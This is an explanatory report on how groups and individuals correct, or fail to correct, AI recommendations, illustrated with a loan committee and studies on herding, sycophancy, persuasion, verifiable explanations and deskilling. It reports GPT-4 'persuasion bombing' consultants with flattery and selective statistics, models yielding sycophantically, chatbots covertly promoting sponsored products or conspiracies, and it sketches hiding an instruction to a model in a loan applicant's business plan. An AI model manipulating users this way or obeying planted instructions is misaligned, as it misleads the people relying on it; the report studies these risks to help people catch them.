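In each round, ten managers each hire one person from one of ten groups of candidates and learn whether the hire succeeded. Managers want as many successes as possible, so they must balance hiring from groups that have done well against trying groups they know little about. Some managers learn only from their own hires, while others see complete and accurate information about everyone's hires and results.

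In the first version, the managers are computer programs that choose by a standard method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each group of candidates, work out which success rates are plausible given the results so far, and how plausible each one is.
2. Draw one success rate at random for each group, with the more plausible rates more likely to come up.
3. Hire from the group with the highest draw, then add the result to the record.

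A group with a short record has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes draws a high rate and gets another chance. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the choices vary less.

Sharing results can lead a whole team to act on the same luck, as an invented example shows. Candidates from groups A and B are equally good and succeed half the time. In the first round, five managers hire from A and, by luck, four of the hires succeed. The other five hire from B and one succeeds. If the managers began with no idea of either success rate and share these results, they all now estimate 71% for A and 29% for B, and each has a 96% chance of choosing A next. If they had kept their results to themselves, each would know only how their own hire turned out, and on average six of the ten would choose A.

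Once nearly everyone hires from A, the managers learn little more about B, so its unlucky start goes uncorrected for a long time. Every manager has used all the evidence properly, but they stop exploring at the same time because they have all used the same evidence.

Gao and Bai ran the market for 1,000 rounds with the simulated managers, 200 rounds with GPT-4o playing the managers, and 50 rounds with 2,000 people recruited online.

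| Managers | Extra success from sharing when one group was best | Hiring by managers who shared when all groups were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2.1% | A few groups received over half of all hires, while some received under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.75% | One group received about 80% of hires |
| People | 17.0% | In over 78% of trials, one group received more than half of the final hires |

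When all groups were equally good, the simulated managers who worked alone gave each group about 10% of their hires, and GPT-4o gave each between 5% and 15%. Sharing was clearly worthwhile when one group was better. When none was, it didn't make hiring more successful, and it put candidates from unlucky groups at a disadvantage. Managers who explored more or started with optimistic expectations of every group reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

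This market had no AI adviser, and real committees differ from it in many other ways. But a lender faces the same problem because it learns only from the loans it makes. If several bakers happen to default early on, and the committee and its model both conclude that bakers are bad risks, later bakers will get few chances to prove them wrong. A member who disagrees will have little evidence to cite, because the committee has refused most of the loans that could have provided it.

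Groups learn slowly for a different reason when members see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. *Rational groupthink* is a mathematical study of people who repeatedly receive private information and watch what the others do. In its model, even perfectly rational people may ignore their own information and make the same choice for long periods, because everyone else's agreement seems to outweigh it. When the private information follows a bell curve, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who can see each other's information directly. On the credit committee, a show of hands would reveal that two members favour refusal, but not that both were relying on the same line on the screen.

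### Conditions that favour correction

A group seems most likely to correct a machine when one member can prove the mistake to the others. Members could do this with the logic puzzles but not with the defendants. The extract from the court register would make the baker's case more like a puzzle. No document would settle a disagreement about how much thin reserves matter, so the group is more likely to let the AI's figure decide.

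It probably also helps if members write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, then reveal their answers and reasons together. Two people who each doubt the refusal would learn of each other's doubts before either had to speak up alone. But members who answer privately can still all make the same mistake. Three loan officers who trained at the same bank, for example, may all trust a court record too readily. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), people's estimates of a temperature were 14 to 18 degrees too low on average before they saw anyone else's. The whole group's bias predicted later errors better than a person's own starting bias did.

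Members who know different facts are more useful than members who only have different temperaments. In the COMPAS experiment, every member had read the same profile, and the mixed groups followed the tool less but were no more accurate. The committee member who has seen the school contract can add information that the model and the other two members lack. An AI that posts its recommendation and then stays silent would presumably leave more room for such contributions than one that replies to every message, but Nixon and colleagues did not test a silent one.

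The rule for acting on a doubt may matter as much as how many people have one. In the earlier hypothetical example, each member has a 30% chance of noticing a wrong recommendation. Here, each also has a 10% chance of wrongly doubting a right one, and 15 out of 100 recommendations are wrong.

| Who has to object before the file gets a second look | Wrong recommendations re-examined (of 15) | Right recommendations re-examined (of 85) |
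|---|---|---|
| One officer, working alone | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| At least two of three members | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Any one of three members | 9.9 | 23.0 |

A committee that needs a majority catches fewer errors than a single officer would, because members who notice a mistake are usually outvoted. If any one member can trigger a second look, the committee catches three times as many errors as it does under majority rule. It also re-examines 23 sound recommendations, which takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the committee requires better evidence to reverse a recommendation than to re-examine it.

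These figures hold only if the members' doubts are independent. If all three read the AI's answer first and react to it the same way, the committee catches the same four or five errors as one officer working alone.

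## Does questioning an AI system correct its answer?

A committee member who doubts an AI's recommendation can question the AI about it. Suppose the baker's lender has added a chatbot that writes up each recommendation and answers questions about it. The member asks the chatbot whether it is sure that the court judgment belongs to the baker. The chatbot might defend the recommendation or withdraw it, and either response could be a mistake.

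### Persuasion bombing

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, responded when staff at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned its work. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the task, which was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies to 72 consultants who tried to validate its suggestions. The harder the consultants pushed, the harder GPT-4 defended its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Its replies escalated in three stages:

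1. It produced a flood of statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider range of tactics, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". They group the tactics under Aristotle's headings of credibility, logic and emotion. GPT-4's appeals to credibility were admitting errors but presenting them as minor, displaying its calculations, or blaming the consultant for not providing data. Its logical appeals included precise-looking figures and comparisons that fitted its existing conclusion. Its emotional appeals included echoing the consultant's wording and using "we". A consultant could easily take an apology followed by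 new calculations as a sign that GPT-4 had reconsidered.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. MIT Sloan describes 244 BCG employees who did the brand task with access to GPT-4, so the 72 were probably those who tried to validate its answers. The 4,339 prompts probably came from all 244, since Fortune (2026) reports nearly 5,000 interactions for the whole group, or about 20 each, while 4,339 prompts from 72 people would be about 60 each.

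It is also unclear how often the persuasion worked, because Walsh gives no figures for what the 72 consultants finally recommended. They were part of a larger experiment, for which Empirical Economics of AI, a research database, lists 373 people on this task. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to pick the right brand than those who worked without AI. But that gap includes people who accepted GPT-4's first answer without question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pushing back.

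Long conversations with the model may not have been the best approach. AllMind's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* summarises how the 244 worked. The "centaurs", the 14% who used GPT-4 for selected parts of the job, were the most accurate. The "cyborgs", the 60% who went back and forth with it throughout, were less accurate. But people chose how they worked, so the centaurs may just have been better at the task.

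Downes, a critic of the study, objects that GPT-4 is dated and that a business case like this may have no correct answer. Another problem is that many consultants asked for clarification or justification, so a model that responded with more data was doing what they asked. Skills4Good AI, a training firm, says GPT-4 escalated in all 132 attempts at validation. If that is right, GPT-4 behaved very differently from how models usually do when researchers challenge them on questions with short answers.

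### Sycophancy

In those tests, the more common complaint is that models give in. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic chatbot would drop the court judgment from its reasons as soon as the committee member questioned it, even if the baker did owe the money.

Researchers partly blame sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, on training with human ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. Some researchers found that models already agreed with users before this training, while others found little sycophancy until later. The paper also notes that models change their answers more often when the user names an alternative than when the user only expresses doubt, and that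 repeated pushback overturns more answers.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured which circumstances matter most to whether an AI yields. They built a statistical model to predict when it would, then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the model fitted the data.

| Factor removed | Loss of fit (McFadden R²) |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.485 |
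| Family of AI model | 0.139 |
| Tactic the user applied | 0.009 |

Tasks differ in how much effort the AI needs to verify the user's claim and in whether its developer has trained it to resist such claims. The way the user applied pressure made little difference. The AI systems endorsed users' personal choices in 77% of conversations, though such choices may have no right answer for the AI to abandon. On hard problems, most concessions came from models that could not reliably solve the problem.

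Yang and colleagues found that more reasoning stopped two models from adopting the user's claim on puzzles that take many steps to solve. The models had previously adopted it in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations, but never did so at their maximum reasoning setting. Giving way may therefore be largely avoidable on problems that a current model can work through.

A challenge is also supposed to correct wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges containing no new information made models abandon right answers but did not correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, found that even an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if the model is allowed to reason before it answers again. The results may differ because *Not One Belief* tested factual questions. A model can redo a calculation, but thinking longer won't supply a fact it never learned.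 The chatbot could recalculate the baker's monthly repayments when a member questions them, but reasoning about the file would not reveal whose court judgment it is.

Researchers can weaken sycophancy by adjusting a model's internal activity, but *Room to Reconsider* cites work showing that this also makes the model less willing to agree with users who are right. Extra scepticism had the same drawback for the loan officer in the earlier example.

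A good argument for a wrong answer is especially likely to mislead a model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises along with a wrong suggestion, presented in one of three ways. When the suggestion came with a mistaken solution written by another AI model, performance fell by an average of 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. Some of the strongest models were among the most vulnerable. If a loan officer pastes one chatbot's argument into another and the second chatbot agrees, the agreement may show only that the argument was well written.

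Published rates of sycophancy are difficult to compare. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows that some researchers challenged an answer the model had already given, while others put a user's biography before a question of opinion, which has no correct answer. One well-known experiment on ten models had no control in which researchers asked again without pressure. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

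### What a firm or a changed answer tells the user

The committee may learn little from the chatbot's response. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 85 right, and a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer. One chatbot changes many answers, almost regardless of whether they were right. The other rechecks its work and changes mostly wrong answers.

| | Chatbot that wavers | Chatbot that rechecks |
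|---|---|---|
| Right answers it changes (of 85) | 17 | 3 |
| Wrong answers it changes (of 15) | 5 | 9 |
| Chance that an answer it defends is right | 87% | 93% |
| Chance that an answer it gives up was right | 77% | 25% |
| Right answers after all the questioning | 73 | 91 |

When the wavering chatbot defends an answer, the user's confidence should rise only from 85% to 87%. When it backs down, its first answer was still probably right, so a user who accepts every change loses 12 correct answers. Questioning the other chatbot gains the user six correct answers. A chatbot that defended every answer, as GPT-4 reportedly did with the consultants, would leave the user's confidence at 85%.

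The user can't tell from one conversation which chatbot they have, since all three can apologise and give reasons. The lender could find out by asking the same neutral question about many past cases whose answers it knows, then counting how often the chatbot changes a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one. The question has to be neutral because the chatbot may just repeat any answer a member suggests. Yang and colleagues also advise users to state the question instead of their preferred answer.

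### How far AI can shift opinions

People may not argue much with a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to change participants' minds, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many assumed that an AI's position is fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. The research on sycophancy suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

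AI systems can also be more persuasive than professionals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In a separate test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

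The AI's main advantage seems to have been how fast it produced information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Limiting a chatbot to short replies might therefore reduce its advantage, but *Room to Reconsider* found that models correct themselves better when they have space to reason. A lender could get both benefits by letting the model reason at length before giving the committee a short answer.

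An AI system can give more information without giving better information. In three earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. PsyPost describes election experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence. About a third of the change in people's opinions remained weeks later. But a false claim can still serve as evidence in a conversation, because the listener rarely stops to check it.

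In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Some models argued against the theory and others argued for it. Both substantially changed people's beliefs, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative. However, arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of promoting one. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

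These effects may be smaller outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that in Hackenburg's study AI moved opinions about five points more than expert humans did, but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world, perhaps because few people choose to talk at length with a political chatbot. If so, the finding is less reassuring for an office, where reading what the AI writes is part of the job. But a credit committee can consult a file, while people discussing politics in an experiment usually have only what they remember.

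### Steering a recommendation from outside

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A recommendation can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true, because someone may have secretly chosen which facts it includes.

An outsider can influence an AI system's answer through the material the system reads. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it has to assess as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. A loan applicant could therefore put an instruction to the model in a business plan, where the committee is unlikely to notice it. Someone more careful might instead fill the websites the model searches with favourable reviews of a business, so that even an accurate summary of those sources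 would mislead the committee.

A vendor can steer the system through its configuration, because most chatbots follow standing instructions that users never see. In Costello's experiments, instructions determined which side the models argued. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on commercial steering with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored products to promote. The random selection makes any steering measurable, because people unaffected by it would choose sponsored books about 20% of the time.

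A vendor can also cause a bias unintentionally, for example by training the model on unrepresentative data. Questioning the chatbot is a poor way to find either kind of bias. If a planted document shaped the recommendation, the chatbot will probably cite that document to justify it, and a vendor that instructs the chatbot to favour a product can also instruct it not to mention this. The committee would learn more by removing the business plan, running the application again and checking whether the recommendation changed by more than the plan's real contents could justify.

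### Explanations that let people check

Running the application again is a check whose result doesn't depend on how well the chatbot argues. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the same idea to explanations. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer matters much less.

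Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze alone. If the AI highlights its route, the person can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that can take an extremely long time to find but are quick to check.

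Quick checks can make even a mediocre AI useful. Suppose a person working alone solves 75 of 100 mazes and the AI solves 70, each with a route that the person can check. The person can check and accept those 70 without judging how trustworthy the AI seems, then work on the other 30. Even if these are harder than average and the person solves only half of them, the total is 85, more than either would solve alone.

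The check may work in only one direction. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it has none, because another route may work.

Fok and Weld used this idea to make sense of 29 earlier experimental results.

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Results | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

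In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may not have helped. One of the failures involved lending decisions and used an explanation that showed how much each input had influenced the AI, similar to the list on the credit committee's screen. Such a list describes the model's process, but nobody can use it to work out whether the baker will repay.

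The pattern is striking but less conclusive than it looks, because there were only five successes and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public. The theory does fit the logic puzzles discussed earlier, in which one student could prove an error to the rest of the group. Fok and Weld note that psychologists call this property demonstrability.

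An explanation can also look checkable when it isn't. In the CORA experiment, most physicians who had known the right answer abandoned it when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. Readers can verify an answer by opening its source only if the source settles the question.

### A proof that nobody has to trust

A mathematical proof is the extreme case of an answer that people can check without trusting its author. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities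 certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result.

A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to get through those 17 million lines. Nobody had to read them, or decide whether Claude was honest or sounded sure of itself. If a mathematician had asked Claude whether it was certain, the answer would not have affected the result.

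Checking a proof in Lean still requires some human judgment. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so people have to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. They also have to trust the relatively small program at Lean's core. But this is far less work than reading the proof, and any expert who doubts the result can repeat the check on another computer.

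### Which workplace answers people can check

Most work has less clear-cut answers than mathematics, but some parts come close. People can check each output below without asking the AI.

| AI output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A total or repayment schedule | Recalculate it from the original figures | Whether the figures are right |
| Computer code | Run it against tests that someone else wrote | Situations the tests don't cover |
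| A staff rota | Compare it with the rules on hours and cover | Whether a better rota exists |
| A quotation or legal citation | Read the original | Whether other sources disagree |
| A summary of a long report | Compare each claim with the report | What it omits, unless someone reads the whole report |
| A forecast | Wait for the outcome, and score many forecasts together | Whether this forecast is sound, at the time of the decision |
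| A choice of strategy | Check the facts and sums behind it | Whether it is the best choice |

In an invented example from Skills4Good AI, a lawyer doubts that a court case supports a chatbot's argument and asks the chatbot to look again. It replies with a longer analysis and three more authorities, which only complicate the question. The lawyer settles it by reading the original decision, which applies only to consumer contracts and not to commercial ones like the client's.

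The BCG consultants could similarly have checked part of their task, because they had the fictitious company's data and could have recalculated any figure in GPT-4's answers. But the choice between brands also depended on how they interpreted the interviews and weighed the risks, which no calculation could settle. GPT-4's answers could therefore include many correct statistics and still support a poor choice.

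In the baker's application, too, the lender can check a court register to see whose debt it was, confirm the contract with the schools, and use a spreadsheet to work out whether the bakery's income would cover the repayments. None of these checks can verify the 71% estimate, which the lender can test only on many applicants with similar scores.

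## How judgment and systems drift over months of use

Suppose the lender tests its model in January and finds that about 71 in 100 applicants with the baker's score repay, and that its committee catches most of the model's mistakes. By June both results could be out of date, even though nobody decided to change anything. Drift can happen in four ways: members' beliefs may move towards the model's bias, their skills may fade, they may check less after a long run of correct recommendations, and the system may change. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions or from records of ordinary work, so several of the findings below have other plausible explanations.

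### Beliefs that move towards the machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a small bias passed from people to an AI system and then to other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

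The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. In the extreme case, the answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match about half of them, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Training rewards matches, so the network learns to answer "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with random answers. When they used accurate answers with the same three-point tilt, the network's bias stayed at three points. A model that a lender trains on its committee's past decisions could exaggerate the committee's bias in the same way if loan officers often disagree about similar files.

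Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with the network's help. For each set, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers gradually became more biased, with the share of "more sad" answers rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change. The AI label accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers told people the network's answers came from a person, the share reached only 55.3%.

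A committee member who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can still repeat the AI's bias, because they may already have absorbed it from last month's files.

People can also learn from an accurate algorithm. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about two points. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

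Each experiment took place in a single session, and Glickman and Sharot don't know whether the bias lasts. Repayment records could also correct a bias towards approving too many loans, but refused applicants leave no such records.

### Spirals with an agreeable chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen whatever the user already thinks, even though it has no fixed bias to pass on. The user states an opinion, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back holding that opinion more firmly.

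Suppose a committee member is 60% sure that the baker will default, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The member discusses the file with a chatbot three times, and the chatbot agrees each time. If the member treats each agreement as evidence that doubles the odds, they rise to 3, then 6, then 12 to 1, and the member ends up 92% sure. But a chatbot that would have agreed with either opinion has provided no evidence, so the member should still be 60% sure. A colleague who began 60% sure that the baker would repay could become 92% sure of that in the same way.

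Knowing about sycophancy helps only partly. Suppose the member realises that the chatbot agrees with 90% of correct opinions and 70% of wrong ones. Each agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, but three agreements still raise the member's confidence to 76% if the member treats them as independent. They are unlikely to be independent, since a chatbot that agreed with an argument on Monday will probably agree with it again on Tuesday.

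People may also prefer sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found sycophantic responses across leading models. These responses increased users' trust in the AI and dependence on it, and made them less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair the relationship. Greater dependence would give a spiral more time to develop, but these findings do not show that beliefs become more extreme over months. People with strong beliefs may also seek out long conversations with chatbots, so the two could be correlated even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

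### Skills that fade without practice

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the loss of clinical competence when automation reduces independent practice. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

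Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI help.

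But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline, but the study had no centres without AI, so it could not show whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

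With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a higher share than without it in the same months but a lower one than before they began using it. Either they had become so much worse at searching on their own that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

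| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured skill after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish decline could therefore come from a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which disappears once the software is removed. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The trial could also have missed a modest loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

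*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese hospital. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further, and the others did not change significantly. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide some deskilling.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skills, for example by leaving some of the spotting to the software and concentrating on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating. Together,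 the three studies make deskilling plausible but don't establish that it lasts.

### Checking that relaxes after a run of correct answers

A loan officer who can still find a model's mistakes may stop looking for them. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a file properly. If the model is wrong in one file out of ten, the officer spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each mistake. If it is wrong in one out of 50, the average rises to more than eight hours. Checking less as a system proves reliable is sensible up to a point.

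Officers judge the model's reliability by the mistakes they find. If the model is wrong in 40 of 1,000 files, an officer who catches 80% of the mistakes sees 32, and one who catches 40% sees only 16. The less carefully officers check, the more accurate the model looks, and the less reason they see to check. A run of correct files is also weaker evidence than it feels, because a model that is wrong 4% of the time still has about a 13% chance of getting 50 files in a row right.

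Bainbridge also warned that attention fades when almost nothing happens, and research that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises finds that people detect a signal less often the rarer it is. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites work that explains complacency as people paying less attention to whatever a machine is handling. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

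A better model therefore makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch, though the lender may still miss fewer mistakes overall. If the model improves from 40 mistakes per 1,000 files to ten, and the committee catches 50% of them instead of 80%, missed mistakes fall from eight to five.

Software development records show reviewers approving more AI-written code as they gain experience. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects in 2025. On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 who did at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.8% in the last. Their written comments did not become shorter or less specific, so a manager who read only the comments would not have seen the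 change.

These reviewers may have become careless, but the AI agents may also have improved over the 207 days, or people may have learned which jobs to give them. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. That difference may not reflect carelessness either, because people who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

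### Systems that change while people use them

A model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the cases it receives change. Engineers call this data shift. The lender's model in the earlier example correctly judged 90% of established businesses and 65% of new ones. If new businesses grow from a fifth of the applicants to half, the same model's overall accuracy will fall from 85% to 77.5%. The link between the inputs and the outcome can also change. If the price of flour doubled, bakers with the same reserves and trading history would default more often, and a score of 71% would be too optimistic.

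An update changes the model itself. Suppose a new version gets 88 of 100 cases right instead of 85, by correcting nine old mistakes and introducing six new ones. It is more accurate, but half of its 12 mistakes are in the types of cases where the committee has learned to trust the model. Unless the vendor announces the update, members have no reason to check those cases.

Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. It may have performed just as poorly on its first day, so this doesn't prove drift. But doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge accuracy across thousands of patients, so they can miss poor performance, and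 a gradual decline would be just as hard to notice.

Users do respond to changes they can observe. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 students in 17 teams who worked with an AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes. The AI challenged quick agreement in some teams and encouraged quiet members to speak in others. The researchers reconfigured it after the first session and excluded the third of the five sessions because of a technical fault. Students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more, and their earlier trust in AI did not predict their ratings.

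It is much easier to see how much an AI writes than how often it is wrong, and Nixon and colleagues did not measure whether students caught its mistakes. Teams with the encouraging AI always rated it less helpful than other teams rated theirs, but their ratings of their own collaboration started lower and ended higher. The AI may have helped them work together, or they may have bonded over putting up with what students called an "annoying cheerleader" in their recorded reflections. A lender that surveyed its staff only in the first week would miss such a gradual change.

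### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Most organisations could easily count how often their staff override the AI, and Sánchez suggests studying this rate as a safety indicator. But a falling rate has two different explanations. The figures below are invented and leave out overrides of correct recommendations. The committee reviews 1,000 files in each period.

| | January | June, if the model has improved | June, if members check less |
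|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Share the committee catches | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Overrides | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Mistakes that get through | 8 | 6 | 16 |

Both columns have 24 overrides, so the lender can't tell from that count which one describes its committee. It also needs to know how many mistakes there were to catch.

### Measuring drift with planted errors

The lender can test the reviewers by adding files with known errors to the committee's ordinary work, counting how many the committee catches, and removing the files before they affect anyone. Improving the model doesn't change the number of planted errors, so a fall in the share caught suggests that the reviewers have become worse at spotting them.

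The number of planted errors needed in each period depends on the two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, that the lender wants to tell apart:

errors per period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects the conventional choices of a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, the lender needs 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 errors in each period. To tell 80% from 70%, it needs about 290. The formula treats every catch as independent, so a lender that tests the same three people repeatedly should plan for more errors.

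Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, the lender would need about 2,000 cases in each period to collect 80 errors, and someone would have to establish the correct answer for each case.

A committee that reviews 15 files a session would need 80 sessions if the lender planted one error per session. Mistakes would then appear in about 10% of files instead of 4%. People find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high. The comparison between January and June is still fair if the lender plants equally difficult errors equally often in both periods. The lender could draw both sets at random from the model's own past mistakes, though these include only mistakes that somebody discovered.

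The lender should also count how often members reject correct recommendations. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, combines the two rates into a measure of how well people tell good recommendations from bad:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct recommendations rejected)

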